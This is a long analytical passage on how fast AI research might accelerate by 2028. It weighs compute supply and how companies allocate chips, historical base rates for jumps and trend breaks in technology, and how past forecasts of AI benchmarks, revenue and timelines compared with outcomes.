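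The experiments behind the frontier figure used at most 10^18 operations, so the figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also left out gains from training after the base model is finished and did not test better data, which Ho thinks may account for most software progress. He notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If better data can keep improving models of the same size, the training bottleneck is weaker. Even so, he came away thinking a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, so he takes the bottleneck more seriously than Davidson does.

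Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research at the University of Chicago which found that the algorithms that help most at scale also need the most compute to discover and test. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow both the search for these algorithms and their use.

### How companies divide their chips

No public data show how much compute goes to experiments alone. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has the closest estimates. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies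 never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

At OpenAI, everything outside the final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute. The two figures probably define training differently, but the gap shows how uncertain that assumption was.

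Companies also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving its models in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year, about 60% of the $6.8 billion total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A company in OpenAI's position could therefore get a one-time doubling of its R&D compute by cutting off every customer.

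### The supply of chips to 2028

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides most of the growth rates below. The rate for the largest data centre comes from a separate Epoch AI series, in which the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Total computing capacity | 2.6× |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× |
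| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× |

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth has since slowed. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The capacity to run agents is growing much faster than raw computing capacity, so AI labour is becoming more plentiful relative to the chips available for experiments. How well one can replace the other therefore matters more.

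The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.6-fold, their share would reach 55% to 73% by the end of 2028. Google and Meta own about a third of the world total, although Google rents some of its chips to others. By about the end of 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be close to the limit of what they can rent.

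After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as the industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. For the leading companies' compute to keep growing fourfold a year, that spending would have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even if spending stayed constant, companies would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving, so progress would not stop abruptly.

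Money could become a constraint sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to the listing in its *AI data centers*. The companies would then have to draw on reserves or raise outside money, which would make their plans more dependent on lenders and investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, there were already signs that computing power was scarce. Hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a shortage soon if trends continue, particularly for agents that work through long documents or histories.

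Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips are more efficient. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while its power capacity tripled each year to reach 1.9 gigawatts. Three more years of tripling would take it to about 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028. In mid-2026, all the AI computing in the world drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. OpenAI itself forecasts slower growth, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. These figures give reason to doubt that the growth of 2024 and 2025 will continue, though they don't show that electricity will run out by 2028.

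### What the acceleration of 2026 rules out

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software progress sped up two- to threefold, and staff informally report a labour uplift of about twelvefold. If labour could hardly replace compute (σ = 0.2), a twelvefold uplift would have raised research output by only a fifth. With the elasticity from manufacturing, it would have multiplied output by about 2.6, and with a Cobb-Douglas function by about 3.5. The last two results are both close enough to Cotra's estimate that the evidence cannot distinguish between them, so a ceiling at several times today's pace remains possible, as Davidson also concluded. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it was not confident.

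Tadepalli's objection applies here too, since experiment compute may also have grown faster than before. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third. That is a more than threefold rise in six months, compared with 2.7-fold over the whole previous year. Much of the new compute must have gone to customers, because revenue was also growing extremely fast, and there is no public figure for how much went to experiments. If a large share did, labour may be a worse substitute for compute than it appears.

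A compute ceiling should become easier to detect as labour uplift grows. If labour uplift rose from tenfold to a hundredfold while compute stayed the same, research output would rise from 2.4 to only 3.9 times its original level under the manufacturing elasticity. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, it would rise from 3.2 to 10 times.

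## Base rates from earlier technologies and from AI itself

Nobody yet knows where a compute ceiling lies or how quickly AI research gets harder. A forecaster can still make a first estimate from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Insurers, for example, price a new driver's policy using how often drivers of the same age crash, then adjust the price later if the driver turns out to be unusually careful.

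Base rates work well when the past cases are numerous and similar. No industry has handed most of its research to its own product, so a forecaster has to use cases that resemble AI R&D in only some respects. The choice of cases, called the comparison class, largely determines the forecast. Steady progress is normal in fields where research effort grew many times over, while sudden jumps are fairly common among technologies famous for being revolutionary. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, so forecasters cannot yet use a track record to tell which class predicts best.

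### Research that keeps getting harder

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a constant rate. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They divided the R&D spending of the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In 2014 that number was 18 times its 1971 level, yet chips were improving at about the same rate. Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

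The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which firms' spending is counted. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) found an 8-fold fall when they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. When they counted only the spending of Intel, which was tiny in 1971, the fall was 347-fold. They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and that it fell at more than 85% of the firms they examined. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without a lasting increase in productivity growth.

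Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chip density had, by its count, doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. Needing some twenty times as many researchers to achieve that hardly looks like failure. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. That is the right question for AI forecasts, because they also measure progress in doublings.

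Density rose about 3-million-fold in 43 years while research effort rose 18-fold, which gives a difficulty exponent (β) of about 0.2 in the Jones equation. Each doubling of density therefore raised the effort needed for the next by about 14%. Kwa's range for AI software starts higher, at 0.3. If a 1% rise in density had by itself supplied 1% more research effort, the product in Davidson's condition would have been about 5, and chip progress would have accelerated unless something else had run short. Progress stayed steady because the extra effort came from larger budgets, which grew only fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

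Those budgets also grew slowly. Chip firms took about 34 years to raise their research effort tenfold, whereas Cotra roughly guesses that AI had produced a tenfold labour uplift by late 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable, since labour is only one input to research. Still, Moore's law is a poor guide to what happens when research effort rises that quickly.

### Jumps and changes of slope

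The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) extrapolated 38 trends and measured how many years early each new record arrived. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the new record was 95 years early, because a century of progress had taken five years.

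*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once and clearly departed from the earlier trend. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile. Jumps of all sizes were most common in product features, such as the size of ships. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22.

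Some jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold on a different measure. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 their range reached about 1,600 miles, and the first non-stop flight across was around four times as fast as the best liner. AI research could have a similar threshold. If AI became able to run whole projects without waiting for people, years of growth in its speed would raise the pace of research all at once.

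The study's two AI trends showed no large jump. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Lasting changes in slope matter more than jumps for forecasting the pace of progress. Grace found at least one sharp change in slope in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. After a superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin was discovered in 1987, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. A jump may therefore signal faster progress ahead, although Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

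AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of them. It treats that figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of a separate sample of 50 technologies (24%). If only a third of those 12 met AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 8%.

The estimate depends even more on the unit of counting than on the sample. In the AI Impacts data, the rate of large, clear jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year, which implies a 0.2% chance over two years. But many of those years had no new record, and the rate per new data point was 1.4%. The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include about a dozen new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the two years to November 2025. A dozen records at 1.4% each would give a 16%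 chance of at least one such jump, about 80 times the first estimate.

### Fields that automated their own tools

Chip design and DNA sequencing are closer precedents, because each field automated a large part of its own technical work. In the 1970s, engineers still drew much of a chip's layout by hand. Over the next two decades, software took over placing and connecting components, and later it could also turn a written description of what a chip should do into a circuit. Teams could now design chips with millions of transistors, but the number of situations they had to check grew faster than the number of transistors. Verification, which means testing a design before it is manufactured, became a major bottleneck and often took more effort than the design itself.

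Moore's law kept roughly the same pace while engineers automated chip design. Design software helped them use denser chips, but manufacturing largely determined how dense the chips could be, so automating design could not speed up the trend much on its own.

The cost of DNA sequencing did start to fall much faster after companies introduced machines in the mid-2000s that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $10 million in 2007 and about $10,000 in 2011. Geneticists soon had more sequences than they could interpret. The slow steps became working out which genetic differences cause disease and testing treatments on patients, neither of which had become a thousand times cheaper.

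AI's own effect on discovery has been similarly uneven. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in trend in public records up to early August 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for vulnerabilities overall, though exploitation often comes later.

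The data series most relevant to AI R&D measure how efficiently computers do a fixed task, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven it collected. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Five of its improvements are credited to AI, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. In another contest, on image recognition, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not outstanding by historical standards.

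METR found this puzzling, given how well AI had done on individual optimisation problems. It suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than on optimisation, that optimisation may be harder for AI, or that companies may keep their best efficiency gains secret. Secrecy is plausible enough that we cannot tell from the public record how fast research moved inside the leading companies. That record is still evidence against assuming that AI will speed up every kind of research by a similar amount.

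### AI's own trend breaks

A trend break is a lasting change in the slope of a measured trend, as opposed to a single jump. The number of trend breaks in AI since about 2010 depends on the series. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested data up to May 2024. It found that training compute for all notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and that no alternative fitted reliably better than a constant growth rate. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released, growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. That rate excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3-fold.

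The ten largest language models had a separate slowdown in growth around mid-2020, after they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Their growth has been fairly steady since then, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at fivefold a year from 2020 to late 2026.

Breaks in software efficiency are much harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. METR reports a 700-fold reduction in training time since GPT-2 for the nanoGPT task, which equals about 2.5-fold a year. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured rate depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference, so a different choice could make a break appear or disappear.

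Benchmarks give the clearest evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, so they probably reflect the same event. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found acceleration on three of four measures.

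There may have been another break since. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste by comparing AI systems with human experts. The study fitted separate lines to the scores before and after each model's release date, with at least three models on either side, and chose the date at which two lines improved most on a single one. The doubling time of its main score, a compute multiplier, fell from 14 months to 3 in December 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months for the new rate. METR similarly found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Both changes are recent, so it is too early to be sure they will last.

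### The chance of another break by the end of 2028

A simple model assumes that breaks arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which makes them a Poisson process. With k breaks in n years, the obvious estimate of the rate is k/n, but if k were zero that would make a future break impossible. The Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown rate, avoids this by in effect adding half a break to the count. After averaging over the rates that could have produced the record,

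chance of a break within two years = 1 − (n / (n + 2))^(k + ½)

Suppose we count two breaks in the fourteen years from 2012 to 2026, the slowdown in compute around 2018 and the faster benchmark progress from 2024. The chance of another within two years is then 1 − (14/16)^2.5, or about 30%. Other reasonable ways of counting give very different answers.

| What counts as a break | k | n | Chance within two years |
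|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth for all notable models, 2010 to 2024 | 0 | 14 | 6% |
| Only the speed-up of 2024, since 2012 | 1 | 14 | 18% |
| The changes of 2018 and 2024, since 2010 | 2 | 17 | 24% |
| The changes of 2018 and 2024, since 2012 | 2 | 14 | 28% |
| The same two and the recent speed-up at Anthropic | 3 | 14 | 37% |
| All five dated breaks in compute, benchmarks and research taste | 5 | 14 | 52% |
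| The speed-up of 2024 and the one at Anthropic, since 2022 | 2 | 5 | 57% |

The 52% is probably too high, because it counts the two benchmark changes of 2024 separately. The problem with the 57% is that its count starts shortly before a burst of breaks. But even if two breaks in fourteen years is the right count, two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. A 90% range for that rate puts the chance of a break within two years anywhere between 8% and 55%.

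The assumption that breaks occur at a constant rate is also doubtful. In the AI Impacts data, 14 of the 20 trends with at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress had several. This may be because some trends are more erratic than others. But if breaks also cluster in time, the changes since 2024 make another break more likely than the formula implies.

The 28% chance of a break includes slowdowns and accelerations smaller than a doubling. One of the two breaks was a slowdown, and the speed-up of 2024 ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the measure. The 18% in the second row is closer to the chance of a new acceleration of any size, and a doubling would be less likely still. If a break came in late 2028, no one could tell by the end of that year whether it was a break or a single jump.

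### Whether any precedent applies

If AI takes over AI research, all of these past rates of trend breaks may be poor predictors of the future rate, because no earlier technology did the research on its successors. A faster aeroplane does not design the next aeroplane, and a sequencing machine does not decide which experiment to run.

But earlier general-purpose technologies did feed back into their own production. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have for decades used computers to design chips for better computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that most technologies have some feedback of this kind. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of technologies that preserve and share knowledge, so each researcher has less work to repeat. Progress can then accelerate even while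 each improvement takes more work. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, according to AI Impacts.

Earlier technologies also fed back into their own progress, but AI's feedback could be much stronger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and the paper adds that this figure has been rising. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 9% per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, while 15% would make it about seven times as productive. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose and said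 they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The historical rate of breaks is a reasonable starting point if feedback in AI stays about as weak as it was in chip design, but it will understate the chance of a speed-up if feedback keeps getting stronger. Precedents remain more useful for anticipating slowdowns. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the 2018 slowdown to training runs outgrowing smaller clusters and needing large dedicated ones and better hardware. Companies still depend on physical construction, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

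## How past forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters usually adjust base rates by judgement, and their past judgements show which way they tend to err. For AI, that record is short. Since 2021, several groups have recorded numerical forecasts and checked them later, but most of these concern benchmark scores a year or two ahead. Few concern AI's effects on the world, and even fewer concern the speed of AI research.

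### Benchmark scores and contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June through 2025. They included MATH, a set of competition problems which his group had released, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast in understanding video, but somewhat slower in making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

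Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made their forecasts look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would pass 50% by 2026, and the score passed 50% in 2022.

Timing made the miss on MATH look larger. Google published the record score, set by its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

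Steinhardt then registered his own predictions for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he reported that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly high for MATH and slightly low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU again. Their July 2022 median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, according to a comment on Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

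The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four outcomes measured AI capability: scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. They were most surprised by the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025 after superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

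The superforecasters erred partly because they didn't account for results that were already public or about to be. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva had just reached 50%, and by June 2023 the record was almost 70%.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It covered five benchmarks with some bearing on AI research:

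- RE-Bench sets open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in Python software.
- Cybench draws on professional cybersecurity competitions.
- OSWorld tests simple computer use.
- FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would attract scrutiny. The FrontierMath result is weaker evidence of forecasting skill because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so late respondents already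 knew about more than half of the year's gain.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel called LEAP since June 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives their answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The forecast was not necessarily bad, because events with a 20% probability should happen a fifth of the time. But if the experts had spread that 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have put only about 5% on the first fourteen months.

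According to AIgazine, 23% of the experts expected AI to solve FrontierMath by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

A later LEAP survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its organisers asked forecasters to predict the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, as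 in METR's original trend. By the time of the survey, the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate it would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

| Forecast made | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Aug 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | 11 points too low |
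| July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | Full distribution | 69.6% | Slightly too high (41st percentile) |
| July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | Full distribution | 86.4% | Slightly too low (66th percentile) |
| 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, July 2025 | Far too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
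| Winter 2024–25 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| Aug–Sept 2025 | Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | Yes, Nov 2026 | Too low, though one case proves little |
| Apr–May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

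Errors in percentage points are hard to compare, because a benchmark near 0% has more room to rise than one near 80%. A fairer measure is the forecast gain as a percentage of the actual gain. This was 13% for MATH in 2022. For the five 2025 benchmarks, it ranged from 57% (Cybench) to 127% (SWE-bench Verified), with a median of 94%. By 2025, at least in a group that followed AI closely, forecasters had largely stopped underestimating benchmark progress over a single year.

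### Effects on the world

The common claim that forecasters underestimate benchmark gains and overestimate what AI will do outside the laboratory is only partly right. Epoch AI quotes a version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people expecting rapid progress predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The claim about benchmarks fits 2022 well but 2025 only partly. The claim about effects outside the laboratory is wrong for revenue, the best-measured effect in the survey.

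AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the organisers' starting point of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the respondents' growth rate to that total gives about $22 billion, so they still underestimated growth by a factor of 1.4.

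Cotra, who came third among the 421 respondents, made the same mistake. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Respondents also underestimated the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from AI. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' rating for this risk from medium to high within the year, and it did. They overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

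*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes in their own work. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. These ratios combine forecasters' errors about how models would score on METR's tasks with the difference between those tidy tasks and messy real work. That difference would exist even if every benchmark forecast had been perfect. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to read a benchmark time horizon as the length of project that a company can hand over to AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether forecasters expect benchmark scores to rise faster than they do.

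Forecasters have overestimated progress in some other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with superforecasters' median forecast of 0.32 million. Both technologies require physical plants, while software can reach millions of customers without new factories, as long as the chips to run it exist. This may be why forecasters underestimated AI revenue.

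### Dates for human-level AI

Long-range forecasts are much harder to grade, because few deadlines have passed. The early ones were too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost three decades after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

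Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made, so those predictions carry little information about the actual date. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those in earlier predictions that had already failed.

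Recent surveys of AI researchers have shifted toward earlier dates. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked published AI researchers when unaided machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It is too early to check these forecasts against outcomes, but the thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys suggests that respondents hadn't previously given much weight to progress as fast as they saw that year.

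Models with explicit inputs have a similar weakness. In 2020 Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI by estimating how much computation it would need and when someone could afford it. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but that she had assumed algorithms improve by 30% a year when the better figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. Her figure came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

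### Automated AI research

Forecasts of the pace of AI research are the most relevant to 2028 and the hardest to resolve. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% on the assumption that AI would first outperform human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, so that evidence would remove most of the disagreement between the groups.

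The precise question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew about 12-fold a year in those six years, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year for two years to match that. The two-year period must also begin by January 2027 to end in time. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace therefore doesn't resolve the question, although it makes the superforecasters' 8% look low. Eighteen people are too few to support firm conclusions about either group, and METR found signs that some of them interpreted the question differently.

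Leaders of AI companies have tended to make bolder forecasts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Eighteen months later, in September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to a company securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier, but the figure covers one company that builds coding tools, and Amodei was talking about code in general. Anthropic has also predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely.

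*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it contains dated numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 85%, and the best score was 74.5%. Its forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue was $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Progress on METR's time horizon was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether one uses the AI Futures Project's original curve, which contained an error, or the corrected one.

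The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, so the graders averaged by category. Using the individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the measure closest to the scenario's argument, the speed-up of AI research by AI, stood at only 17% of the prediction, while data-centre construction and benchmark scores raised the average. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

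In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. They also dropped several old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores they had predicted badly, so part of the improvement may come from the change in the list. The misses they reported were that China had not consolidated its AI projects, that American companies had not reached the predicted level of security, and that their prediction about public concern was their largest error.

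The AI Futures Project has both pushed back and brought forward its dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Most of the figures below come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Those for April 2026 follow from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which both forecasters moved their median dates earlier by about a year and a half.

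| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

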